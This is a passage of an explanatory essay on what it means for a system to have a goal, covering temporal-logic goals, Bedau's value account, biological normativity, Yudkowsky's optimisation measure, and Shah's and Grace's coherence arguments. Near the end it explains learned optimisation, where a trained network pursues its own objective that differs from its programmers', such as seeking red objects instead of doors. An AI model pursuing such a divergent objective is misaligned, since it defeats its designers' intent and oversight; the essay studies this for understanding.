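The goals come from a small part of temporal logic. A basic goal requires the agent to be in a set of acceptable states and actions either now, at the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues also combine goals into sequences, which the agent must achieve in order, and into alternatives joined by "or". In their example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The number of goals in the longest sequence is the depth, *n*.

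The agent is allowed a failure rate δ, which means its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent has to succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

The proof uses goals that force a choice between two incompatible alternatives. For instance, one might give the agent a goal that it can meet either by having a door open at most three times in ten attempts or by having it open more than three times, and make it commit itself with its first action. A competent agent will tend to choose the likelier alternative. By changing the number and watching for the point at which the agent switches, one can estimate how often the door opens. If *P* is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

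√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If a transition happens half the time and the agent fails only when failure is unavoidable, the error is at most 0.1 when *n* is 51 and at most 0.05 when *n* is 201. If the failure rate is one half, the limit for *n* = 51 rises only to about 0.14. So an agent that can manage long sequences must have a fairly accurate model even if it often fails. By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that we can infer nothing definite about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step.

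This class leaves out "always", so every goal in it can be completed at some point. Richens and colleagues say that they aren't trying to define goal-directed behaviour in general, and a small class is an advantage for their purpose because the theorem then assumes competence only at simple goals. It therefore also applies to an agent that pursues endless goals, provided that the agent can handle the simple ones.

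Among maintenance goals, the omission excludes only those with no time limit. Staying near a target for 100 steps belongs to the class because it is a sequence of 100 goals, each of which requires the agent to be near the target at the next step. A camera that can only follow runners falls outside the theorem anyway, because it lacks the required variety of skills. The theorem allows a moving target if the target's position is part of the state and its movements follow fixed probabilities. A pilot who gradually learns the pursuer's habits would not move with fixed probabilities, unless the state also included what the pilot had learned.

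The theorem is even further from covering open-ended improvement. An environment with a finite number of states has a largest possible fortune, so no agent in it could grow richer at every step for ever, or pass every threshold. Adding "always" as an operator would let us express such goals, but no agent could achieve them without an infinite environment. The theorem also measures performance by the probability of meeting a goal, not by how much the agent gains, so it leaves open whether a system that was good only at getting richer would need a model of its market.

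## From 1992: goals as standards of success

A formula such as "always within *D* of the target" divides histories into successes and failures only after somebody has chosen it, and every history satisfies many other formulas. A stone that sinks in a pond satisfies "eventually at the bottom", but few people would call that the stone's goal. Some philosophers conclude that a goal requires a standard by which behaviour goes well or badly, and that nobody can infer such a standard from a system's movements.

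Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, support this with an argument about error. If a goal were simply whatever state a system settles into, a system could never fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal. And since all living things end up dead, their primary goal would be to die.

The argument defeats any definition based only on where a system ends up. It is less effective against Nagel's definition, which is based on how a system responds to disturbances, because an animal that is cold or hunted acts to stay alive. But stable faults are a problem even for Nagel's definition. The philosopher Mark Bedau pointed out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992) that a defective system can show persistence and plasticity towards the wrong state. If a thermostat's sensor reads five degrees too high, the thermostat will reliably keep the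 room at 15 degrees when the dial is set to 20. Someone who judged only by the room's temperature would conclude that the thermostat's goal is 15 degrees and that it is working correctly.

### Bedau's pendulums

A marble in a bowl shows persistence and plasticity but seems to have no goal, and defenders of the behavioural accounts tried to exclude it by adding conditions about how a system works. Bedau answered most of these conditions with a more elaborate pendulum:

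- Perhaps at least two independent variables must govern the system. Then hang the pendulum from a rubber band, whose length changes with the local temperature.
- Perhaps at least two independent forces must restore the system. Then use a steel bob and put a magnet underneath, so that magnetism and gravity both pull the bob back.
- Perhaps the link between disturbance and correction must be complex and indirect. Then make the temperature of the rubber band depend on the number of vehicles crossing the Golden Gate Bridge.

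Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum. But it would also exclude Nagel's own example, the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other. Nagel finally proposed that the balance between disturbing and restoring forces must depend on how the system is built. Bedau replied that the marble's balance also depends on this, since the marble would stop returning to the bottom of the bowl if someone smashed the bowl.

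Bedau concluded that these systems lack value, not complexity. To test this, he left the marble and bowl as they were and gave them a use. He imagined an animal whose sense of balance depends on an organ like a marble in a bowl, and a person who puts the bowl on a table to find out whether the table is steady. The marble moves as before, but Bedau thought its return to the bottom now contributes to a goal because it benefits someone. Being part of something more complex isn't enough, because a solar system full of moons and comets could contain a simple equilibrium system without having any goals.

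The pendulums show that complexity alone doesn't create a goal, but the missing element could be negative feedback rather than value. In a note, Bedau says that similar conclusions apply to accounts based on feedback, but these examples don't establish that. An animal keeping its balance is a feedback system, so the example of the balance organ doesn't separate benefit from feedback either. A better test would be a feedback device that benefits nobody, such as a thermostat that keeps heating an abandoned house. Many people would say the thermostat is still directed at 20 degrees.

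Bedau has an answer to this case. He proposed value only as a necessary condition, and he allowed that a system need not do any good if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would. The owners installed the thermostat to keep themselves warm, so it qualifies. But Bedau also held that caring about whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal. He therefore needs to explain why the owners' intention counts but caring about the marble doesn't, and he left those details to other papers.

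### Good for whom?

For Bedau, something is good for a system if it promotes or forms part of the system's own interests, which must not depend on how anyone else values the system. Water is good for a plant, although the plant presumably has no attitude to it. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but Bedau denied that the water is good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests. This definition doesn't require an end-state, because a plant can be better or worse off at any time in its life, and no amount of water permanently satisfies its interest in staying healthy.

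The strongest objection is that goal-directedness then depends on contested claims about what is good. Suppose two biologists agree about every movement of a plant that turns towards the light, and about the chemistry behind it, but one believes that plants have interests and the other believes that only creatures with feelings do. On Bedau's view, they should disagree about whether the turning has a goal, and no further experiment on the plant would settle it. Tugby leaves values out of his account of teleology because whether they belong there depends on difficult issues in value theory and metaethics, the study of what values are.

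Bedau replied that his theory only links goals to values. Someone who thinks that people project values onto nature can say the same about goals. The theory is therefore compatible with many views of value, but it still makes goals depend on values, which is what the critics object to. Bedau also pointed out that philosophers no longer agree on a sharp division between facts and values, which is true but leaves the question open.

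His best reply is that the goodness in question isn't moral. A gardener can find out whether water makes a plant healthier. This reply works well for plants if we grant that they have interests and whirlpools don't. But Bedau admitted that explaining this difference would require a theory of value, so the two biologists would still have no way to resolve their disagreement.

### Knowing when to stop

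Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Reading, tried to keep the standard while avoiding the dispute about values. In *Mistakes in action* (*Biological Theory*, 2025), they argue that normativity is integral to goal-directedness, meaning that goal-directed activities can succeed or fail, and can be correct or mistaken. Their standard is how well a living thing does in its environment, which they think can be observed and tested. It doesn't require consciousness, intentions or value judgements.

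The first examples are animals that stop when the job is done. Birds stop collecting sticks when the pile is fit to protect eggs, squirrels store enough food for the winter, and beavers stop adding to a dam when enough water has built up behind it. Stopping is useful evidence of a standard of success. A flood also piles up logs, but it goes on doing so however much water they hold back. An experimenter could drain some of the beavers' pond and see whether they started building again.

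Activities often end for reasons other than achieving their goals. An animal eats to supply its tissues with nutrients, but these usually take several hours to arrive. If it kept eating until then, it would eat far too much. Instead it responds to what Hill and colleagues call markers, physical signs that it is time to start or stop, such as a stretched stomach.

Markers also make mistakes possible. Blood clots when platelets meet a short sequence of amino acids that an injury exposes. The same sequence on a fatty deposit in an uninjured artery can trigger a clot that blocks the artery. The platelets respond to this marker as usual, but Hill and colleagues count the clot as a mistake because the goal of clotting is to prevent dangerous blood loss.

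A strict stopping criterion would exclude maintenance goals, which Hill and colleagues don't intend. They adapt a formula of Nagel's that mentions the "realization or maintenance" of a goal, and they count keeping a steady body temperature as a goal. We can reconcile the criterion with their examples by applying it to actions rather than goals. Shivering stops when the body is warm and starts again when it cools, while the goal of keeping warm continues.

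A camera following a runner needs an even wider criterion, because it may have no reason to stop until the runner does. But it can turn too fast or too slowly, and Hill and colleagues also require actions to be strong enough but not too strong. The criterion then changes from stopping when the job is done to doing as much as the standard requires and no more.

Even the wider version doesn't cover a merchant who is trying to get richer, because no gain would be too large. The closest example from Hill and colleagues is birdsong. Young zebra finches practise their songs thousands of times, and certain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, become more active as a performance approaches the father's song. The bird improves against an internal standard without external reward. But it can get no closer to the father's song than a perfect copy, while the merchant's standard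 would have to rank results without marking any as enough.

The merchant can still make mistakes, such as selling a coat for £50 when another customer would have paid £80. So open-ended improvement can provide a standard of success even though it fails the stopping criterion.

### Staying in existence

Other writers derive the standard from an organism's need to keep existing, as Hans Jonas had done in criticising cybernetics. Barandiaran and Rama start from how the parts of a body depend on one another. The liver and lungs need the heart to pump blood at a certain rate, so a heart that pumps too slowly fails by a standard that comes from the rest of the body. They extend this to behaviour, arguing that an animal's habits also support one another and together form an identity, and that the animal's highest goal is to maintain that whole organisation.

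More specific goals, which contribute to the highest one, can end. In one of Barandiaran and Rama's examples, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass, finds none in the fridge, and tries a shop and then a café. They think how such an action ends is critical. After a success the agent should move on to something else, and after a failure it should try again, try another way or give up. Someone who keeps checking a door they know is locked may not be pursuing a goal.

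The highest goal has no such ending, so these conditions must apply only to particular actions. Barandiaran and Rama also recognise norms with no end to aim at, such as "do not cross this line". They suggest treating the forbidden region as a repellor, a region that behaviour tends to move away from.

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) similarly defines goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining organisation to preserve, recover or create the conditions that keep it viable. The organisation must produce and repair the structures its own activity depends on. Success means continuing rather than breaking down, so its basic goal is a maintenance goal with no end-state.

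They also discuss "open-endedness", by which they mean a system's ability to change the variables and norms that define its success, rather than improvement without limit. A merchant who always prefers a larger fortune isn't open-ended in this sense, because the norm stays the same for life. A merchant who came to care more about reputation than money would be closer to it.

These accounts explain how a standard could arise without a designer, but they may still depend on a judgement about what is good. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, makes this objection to the philosopher Peter McLaughlin's earlier self-maintenance account, which Holt thinks treats persistence as the only good for living things. Defenders can reply that an organism, unlike a whirlpool, makes its own parts, but this difference doesn't explain why continuing to exist should count as success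 for the organism and not for the whirlpool.

Some biological processes also work against the survival of the thing that carries them out. Cells have mechanisms for killing themselves, and Holt argues that a leading version of the self-maintenance view can't assign these mechanisms a function. Holt proposes that a trait can also have a function because it contributes to reproduction or to other systems of the same type.

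The merchant is another difficult case. Money helps a merchant survive, but beyond a certain amount, more makes little difference to survival. Barandiaran and Rama could say that the merchant is maintaining an identity as a trader. But the merchant could do that by breaking even every year, so maintenance doesn't explain the preference for a larger profit.

### A standard from outside

A missile doesn't maintain itself, and its designers set its standard of success. Barandiaran and Rama accept that such a device may be called goal-directed, since it follows a path to an end-state that others have defined. But they deny that it has a purpose of its own, partly because failure has no consequences for a machine. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise separate goals that a designer assigns from those that an organism generates. They think that current AI systems can acquire impressive skills without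 any viability of their own to protect, but they don't rule out artificial systems that maintain themselves. Hill and colleagues define goal-directedness only for living things, so their definition doesn't settle whether a missile is goal-directed.

Bedau counts a guided missile as genuinely goal-directed. A missile that hits an airliner by mistake may benefit nobody, but it still qualifies if the people who launched it intended some benefit.

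Much of this disagreement is about what to call the missile, because nobody denies that it steers towards aircraft or that its designers intended it to. The source of the standard matters more when the missile's behaviour conflicts with the designers' intention. Suppose a technician reverses two wires, and the missile now turns away from every aircraft, however the pilot flies. It fails every time by the designers' standard, but we could predict its path better by describing it as avoiding aircraft.

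### Two senses of "better"

"Better" can mean good for someone, which requires a being with interests, or it can mean higher in a ranking that fits a system's behaviour. The second sense requires only that the system tends to bring about higher-ranked states when lower-ranked ones are also possible. In a ranking that describes what the rewired missile does, getting further from the aircraft is better, although getting closer is better for the people who launched it. Smokers who keep lighting cigarettes likewise rank smoking above not smoking in this descriptive sense, although smoking is worse for them.

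A descriptive ranking can supply a limited standard of success if an observer bases it on how a system usually behaves. If the ranking had to fit everything the system did, no behaviour could count as a failure, which is the problem Barandiaran and Rama found with defining goals as the states that systems settle into. If a missile steers towards aircraft in 95 flights out of 100, we can call the other five failures without asking who benefits. The rewired missile avoids aircraft consistently, so we can call it faulty only by appealing to the designers' intentions or somebody's interests.

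Descriptive rankings are also easy to find. If we rank the marble's positions by height and count lower ones as better, the marble always comes to rest in the best one. The ranking describes the marble correctly, but it gives no reason to think anything is good for the marble.

The two senses also differ on whether improvement can go on without limit. More money probably stops doing a merchant any good at some point. A ranking that describes the merchant's choices need not have such a point, because the merchant may keep choosing the larger fortune long after the extra money has stopped being useful.

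## From 2008: goals as rankings of better and worse

A ranking can describe what a system tends to bring about, whether or not this is good for anyone. In *Optimization* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, uses this kind of ranking to define an optimisation process as one that steers the world towards states higher in its preference ordering. The process needn't be a mind, and Yudkowsky counts natural selection as an optimisation process.

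The definition reflects the way we predict skilled opponents. Someone playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Winning is an end-state, but the definition doesn't require one, or even a best state. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which is highly optimised because almost any other arrangement of its atoms would make a worse vehicle or no vehicle at all. It isn't optimal, because a few arrangements would be faster, safer or more economical.

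### Counting the states that are at least as good

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) turns this into a number:

optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible states ÷ number of states at least as good as the outcome)

The score is measured in bits, and with each extra bit, the share of states at least as good as the one reached halves. If there are eight possible outcomes, the second best scores 2 bits, because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least as good, counting itself. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. A score of 20 bits means that only about one state in a million is at least as good.

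To score a pursuer, we can rank its possible positions by distance from the target. Suppose a torpedo could end up anywhere within 1,000 metres of a ship. If it ends up r metres away on a flat sea, the share of positions at least as close is the area of a circle of radius r divided by the area of a circle of radius 1,000 metres.

| Final distance from the ship | Share of positions at least as close | Score |
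|---|---|---|
| 500 metres | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |
| 250 metres | 1 in 16 | 4 bits |
| 10 metres | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| 1 metre | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |

Both circles are centred on the ship, so the score doesn't depend on where the ship has gone. The torpedo also gets a score even if it misses the ship. The states at least as good as the outcome form a kind of target, but its size depends on how well the torpedo did, and nobody has to fix it in advance.

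The score depends on which states we count as possible. If the torpedo could have ended up anywhere within 2,000 metres, every score in the table would be 2 bits higher. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the share of states with the probability of doing at least as well by default, for example if the system took no action. Suppose the ship is sailing straight at the launcher, and an unguided torpedo would pass within 10 metres of the ship half the time. A guided torpedo that gets to 10 metres then scores 1 bit instead of 13.3.

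This is a better measure of what the steering contributed, but it requires working out the default. A reader of the post objected that this was the entire problem, because getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and any probabilities that captured the difference would already reflect how hard the task is.

### An end-state as a ranking with two levels

Yudkowsky's measure also works for an end-state goal, which is a ranking with only two levels. Suppose a torpedo succeeds only if it comes within 1 metre of the ship. Every hit then scores 19.9 bits, and every miss, however close, scores 0. A miss scores 0 because all the positions in the large circle are at least as good as a miss.

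If we rank positions by distance instead, the 2-metre miss scores 17.9 bits. The extra levels matter to an observer trying to work out what the torpedo is doing, though they may not matter to a navy that cares only about hits. A torpedo that missed fifty ships in a row by 2 metres would score nothing under the two-level ranking, although it was obviously steering towards them.

We can also turn a ranking into an end-state goal by choosing a level and counting everything at or above it as a success. For a merchant who always prefers a larger fortune, that level might be a million pounds.

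### Is general improvement a goal?

Some researchers think that a ranking without a chosen level isn't a goal at all. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, ask how a robot that starts without goals could acquire them. They define a goal as a set of equivalent world states that an agent wants to achieve by its own action. They say that optimisation and general improvement, such as increasing a reward, are "not goals in a narrow sense", because they specify no value to be achieved and so have no definite end. Their reason comes from robot control, where a robot that knows its hand's current and target positions can work out which way to move, but learns from a reward only how well it did.

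Their main theorem seems to count against this denial. They prove that they can approximate any continuous reward function as closely as they like by an expression of this form:

reward = −(distance between goal and outcome)² + a term for the situation + a term for the action

If every reward function contains a hidden goal of this kind, increasing a reward would seem to be a way of approaching a goal after all.

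The merchant shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose the merchant's reward is the price *p* multiplied by the quantity sold, *q*. This fits the theorem, because

*pq* = −½(*p* − *q*)² + ½*p*² + ½*q*²

On this reading, the merchant's hidden goal is to make *q* equal to *p*. At a price of 3, selling 3 coats achieves the goal and brings in 9. But selling 10 brings in 30, and the reward keeps rising with every further coat, because the last term, ½*q*², grows faster than the penalty for missing the "goal". The goal's position is also arbitrary, since the same reward can be written as −¼(2*p* − *q*)² + *p*² + ¼*q*², which puts the goal at 6 coats. Rolf and Asada choose between such versions by making the extra terms as small as possible, but in every version the reward keeps rising as the merchant sells more.

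The method works better when the number of options is limited. Rolf and Asada tried it on 1.6 million records from Yahoo's front page, where a program had to choose which news teaser to show each visitor. With only 49 teasers, there was always a best one to aim for. The program attracted over twice as many clicks as random choice, and it did equally well without the action term as long as it kept at least one dimension of the hidden goal.

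So the theorem doesn't refute the denial, and Rolf and Asada are right that the merchant has no value to achieve, but it is less clear that a goal requires one. If one merchant wants a million pounds and another wants as much as possible, they may make exactly the same choices until they reach a million, comparing the same suppliers and dropping the same products. Rolf and Asada would say that only the first has a goal. After the first million, the first merchant will turn down a profitable deal that the second would accept. Knowing that the second wants as much as possible lets us predict this difference, and it also explains why selling a coat too cheaply is a mistake. Predicting choices and explaining mistakes are the main things we use goals for. The second merchant lacks only the measurable error that a controller needs, and can compare two offers without it.

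### Rankings with no best member

A ranking with no top causes difficulty only when the agent has an endless list of options. A merchant with three offers can take the best of them, even though better offers are conceivable.

*Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, a post on LessWrong, imagines an all-powerful being called Omega, who lets an immortal person name any number and grants that much utility. Omega also makes up for any time or effort spent naming it. Whatever number the person names, a higher one would have been better. In another version, utility stays below 1 because Omega grants 1 − *r* for any positive number *r* that the person names. There is still no best choice, because half of *r* would always have been better. The post concludes that the trouble comes from having unlimited options, whether or not utility has a limit.

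The two versions differ in how much a person loses by settling. Someone who names *r* = 0.001 gets 0.999 and could have gained at most 0.001 more by choosing differently. Someone who names a million in the original version could have had a billion, or any larger amount.

This difference disappears if only the order of the options matters. Suppose options 1, 2, 3 and so on have either the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, or the values 0, ½, ⅔ and so on, which approach 1. The options have the same ranking in both cases, and the same scores on Yudkowsky's measure.

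The sizes of the values matter when the agent has to decide whether to gamble. Suppose it can take option 2 for certain or toss a coin between options 1 and 10. With the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, the gamble is worth 5.5 on average and option 2 is worth 2, so the agent should gamble. With the values that approach 1, the gamble is worth 0.45 on average and option 2 is worth 0.5, so it shouldn't. An observer therefore has to see how a merchant chooses when there is risk to learn which set of values describes the merchant.

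Yudkowsky's measure also misses something by ignoring how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that achieving the second-best of three outcomes is more impressive if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. The post tries several measures that use utilities and finds a flaw in each. With one of them, adding a disaster that has no chance of happening can reduce everyone's score almost to zero.

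### The wine that keeps improving

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock published a puzzle that shows how an agent can do badly by always preferring something better. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes it. Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. The puzzle is when its owner should drink it.

Suppose the owner will live for ever and doesn't mind waiting. On any given day, drinking the wine tomorrow would be better than drinking it today, so an owner who chooses the better option every day never drinks it. That owner gets nothing, whether the wine's value grows without limit or only approaches 1. This is the worst possible outcome, so it scores 0 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Preferring better to worse at each step is therefore not enough to steer towards better outcomes.

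An agent can even end up worse off than if it had done nothing. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne describe a man in Purgatory to whom God offers two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. He accepts, and at the end of that day God offers him two more days in Heaven in return for another day in Hell first. Each deal is good, but because he accepts every one, he spends eternity in Hell. In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014), Bartha, Barker and Hájek discuss this pattern as a discontinuity at infinity, where the value rises with every step but the endless series is worth far less than the values it passes through.

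The owner of the wine could avoid the disaster by satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for stopping at an option that is good enough. For example, the owner could decide to drink the bottle when its value reaches 0.99, which gives the owner an end-state. If the owner has no interest in anything above 0.99, the ranking has changed and now has a top. If the owner still prefers better wine and uses 0.99 only as a rule for stopping, the goal and the stopping point are separate. When values have a limit of 1, stopping at 0.99 gives up at most 0.01, but when values grow without limit, there is no limit to how much more the owner could have gained by waiting.

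Another way out is to commit in advance. A man who could bind himself to accept exactly 1,000 deals would spend 1,000 days in Hell and then 2,000 in Heaven. Committing to 1,001 would be slightly better, so he has to choose a number without a conclusive reason for it, but nearly any number is better than going on for ever. Arntzenius and colleagues use such cases to defend standard decision theory. They argue that if a rule leads to disaster only when people can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. Meacham (2010) replies in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and recommends rejecting it.

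Whoever is right about the rule, the puzzle depends on the wine being worth nothing until the owner stops waiting. Open-ended improvement defeats itself only when its benefits come after the improvement stops. If a merchant cares about how much money they have, a fortune that grows for ever is never a failure, because they have something at every stage. But if they want the money only to spend in retirement, and always put off retiring for one more profitable year, they are in the same position as the owner of the wine.

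### States, histories and distributions

The distance ranking compares single states, since the positions of the torpedo and the ship at one moment are enough to rank a state. Never losing ground, meaning never letting the gap widen, requires a ranking of histories. Suppose one pursuer's distance from its target goes 10, 8, 6, 5, and another's goes 10, 6, 8, 5. Both end at 5, so a ranking of final states puts them level. Scoring every state and adding up the scores also puts them level, because both pursuers passed through the same four distances. But the second pursuer lost ground when its distance went from 6 to 8, and we have to compare the two histories to rank it lower for that.

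We could instead add to the state a record of whether the pursuer has ever lost ground. A single look at the state would then be enough again. This is the same method as including the aircraft's position in a missile's state. It always works, because a state that contained a full record of the past would carry all the information in a history.

Uncertainty is a reason to rank probability distributions over histories rather than single histories. Suppose one way of steering always ends 5 metres from the target, while another ends in contact half the time and 10 metres away the other half. Comparing them means weighing all the histories that each might produce, along with their probabilities. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, therefore define a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of experiences, where an experience is a finite sequence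 of observations and actions. They call a group of equally preferred distributions a telic state, which doesn't have to be an end-state despite its name. They start with the goal and derive the states from it, because the goal determines which differences matter to the agent, whereas the usual approach is to describe the states of the world first and then pick some of them as the goal.

Amir and colleagues applied the idea to rats that chose between two wells of sugar water after sniffing an odour. One well gave either a larger amount or a shorter wait than the other. They assumed that a rat's goal was a weighted mixture of three preferences, for larger amounts, for shorter waits and for the right-hand side, and calculated the weights that best fitted its choices. The weights on amount and waiting time, but not the weight on the right-hand side, were significantly larger for the rats than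 for simulated animals that chose at random. No part of this goal has an end-state, since another large drink always adds to the total.

The result depends on the assumption that the rats had only those three preferences. If a rat was also trying to vary its route, the analysis would not have detected this. Amir and colleagues recognise that many goals aren't totals, and they also describe goals that depend on which actions follow which observations. The goal of never losing ground can take this form if we subtract a point for each move that widens the gap.

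### Any behaviour maximises something

The freedom to rank histories comes at a price. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows that it makes every possible behaviour a perfect pursuit of something. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history so far. Take any policy at all, and define a utility function as follows:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

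The policy earns 1 at every step and no other policy can do better, so it maximises this function. A clock with this kind of utility function would get a point for every tick. Suppose the hands could move or stay still at each of ten ticks. That gives 1,024 possible histories, and the clock produces the single best one, for a score of 10 bits.

Shah, an AI safety researcher, was answering the argument that a very capable AI won't make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, so it must act as if it were maximising expected utility, and will therefore pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones. Shah replied that every system maximises some utility function, so maximising one doesn't make a system goal-directed in any worrying sense. Shah left open the separate argument that people are likely to build goal-directed AI.

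One reply is to allow only rankings of states. This rules out the clock if a state is just the position of the hands. For every tick to be an improvement, one o'clock would have to rank above twelve, two above one, and so on round the dial until twelve ranked above itself, which is impossible. Yudkowsky had ruled out a similar case in *Optimization*, where gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, so the process isn't optimising anything.

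However, apparent cycles can disappear when we describe the states more fully. A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that a prisoner whose jailer keeps offering food, water or a book won't always choose the same thing, because hunger and thirst change. The clock's cycle disappears when we include its spring, which is a little less wound after each tick. "The less wound, the better" is a ranking of states, and the clock moves steadily up it. One could also rank all states equally, so anything the clock did would be as good as anything else. Restricting rankings to states also excludes the goal of never losing ground. We can allow that goal by adding a full record of the past to each state, but then Shah's construction works again.

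Another reply is to allow only rankings that help us predict something. In a 2008 comment on *Optimization*, a reader had raised the triviality problem, that any behaviour could be explained as optimising some preferences. Yudkowsky answered that beliefs about a system's preferences have to make predictions in advance. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a coin tossed 30 times, producing a jumble of heads and tails. A mind that wanted exactly that jumble would have scored 30 bits. But describing what this mind wanted takes as long as writing down the jumble, so supposing it exists gains us nothing. We don't need to suppose a mind behind a coin that always lands heads either, since "it wants to land heads" adds nothing to "it always lands heads". The same is true of a clock that "wants" to run down.

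Ronny Fernandez made this into a definition in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019). A system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as maximising expected utility. Shah's earlier example of a robot that only twitches doesn't meet this definition, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot perfectly and is much shorter than one that models the whole world and works out which twitch is best. Fernandez also offered a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to someone if their best way of predicting it is to treat it as a maximiser. Shah replied that this version is too broad, because laptops would seem goal-directed to the many people who have no better way to predict them.

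The stricter version avoids the laptop problem but has trouble with the missile. An engineer can predict a missile's path by knowing that it turns three times as fast as its line of sight to the target. That rule is at least as short as any account of what the missile is trying to achieve. Someone who doesn't know the rule can still use the distance ranking to predict that the missile will end up close to the aircraft. Whether the missile has a goal therefore depends partly on who is observing it. Yudkowsky accepts this kind of dependence, and says that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict human beings as we predict machines, without mentioning their goals.

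A less subjective test is to change the circumstances and see whether the goal still predicts the behavior. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up every move in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first will still play perfectly, while the second will keep making lines of three and lose. "It is trying to win" therefore predicts only the first program's play in the new game. The merchant also passes this test. If a new tax makes coats unprofitable, "more money is better" predicts that the merchant will stop selling them, while a list of the merchant's past actions doesn't predict the response to the tax. Shah wanted to exclude goals such as "follow this exact policy", but admitted having no theoretical way to distinguish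 them from real goals.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers Shah by looking at the preferences inside the system. Two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one happy to stay and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the couple who disagree will probably settle the matter and drive off. Similarly, an AI assistant might buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to one with morning classes for $7, and then accept $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays a dollar more than at the start and can't go to the classes it upgraded for. Some ranking of histories puts this sequence at the top. But if the assistant itself prefers better memberships and more money, its preferences conflict, and it has a reason to change them. Grace expects such changes to make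 systems more goal-directed on average, but doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is.

This reply requires a system to have preferences distinct from its behaviour. Grace concedes that the argument may not apply to a creature with nothing inside it except tendencies to act in certain ways, and a missile with a sensor and a fixed turning rule seems to be such a system.

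## From 2019: whether correcting a course counts as having a goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on some objective. The system must also represent that objective explicitly. A missile with a sensor and a fixed turning rule seems to contain no preferences, so on this definition it has no goal.

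Their counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. A human designer did the searching, by comparing possible caps until one worked. The cap has a purpose, which is what the designer optimised it to do, but no goal, because it doesn't optimise for anything itself.

Machine learning makes this distinction important, because search can occur at two levels. Programmers choose an objective and a learning algorithm, which adjusts a neural network until it scores well on that objective. The learning algorithm is an optimiser, but the network it produces usually isn't. A network that recognises images, for example, turns a picture into a label. But a network could also learn to search through plans, using an objective of its own that differs from the programmers'. Suppose a network gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door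 is red. If it learns to look for red things instead of doors, it will earn just as much reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would skilfully find its way to the red objects instead of the doors.

The definition also deals with the problem that any behaviour maximises something. Hubinger and colleagues accept that even a brick has a "behavioural objective", if only to behave like that brick. They are interested in the objective a system uses to compare options, which a brick doesn't have. In a footnote, they admit that they don't know whether search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

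### One path or many

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, replied within days that this definition covers only half of what people mean by optimisation. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) describes a selection process as one that constructs a candidate, finds out how good it is, tries others, and then outputs one. Trying a bad candidate wastes time but does no other harm, because only the final output matters.

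A control process has only one path through the world and has to correct it along the way. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly ten routes and keep the best. Each turn affects how close it gets and which turns it can make later. A later post, *Control vs Selection* (2024), describes how one could find the same target by selection, using a hypothetical device that teleports its user to any point in space and back.

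Demski counts some cases that look like selection as control. Suppose a gambler is choosing between slot machines with different, unknown odds. Earlier plays don't change the odds, so the gambler can try every machine in any order, but this is still control because each play wins or loses real money. Similarly, a merchant who compares three written offers before signing one is selecting, while a merchant who tries each supplier for a season is controlling, because he bears the results of any bad seasons.

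A selection process stops when it produces its output, but the goal it serves need not have an end-state. A trading program could compare offers every morning indefinitely, using a ranking with no top. So the 2019 definition allows open-ended improvement. It excludes the thermostat and the camera that follows a runner because of how they work, not because they never finish. It excludes the missile, which does finish, for the same reason.

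The difference between selection and control also affects how optimisation is measured. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power depends on the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one. A selection process has an explicit list of options and score, so anyone can compare its output with a random candidate. With a controller, an observer has to decide which other paths were possible, and may also have to infer what the controller was steering towards.

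### From bottle cap to chess program

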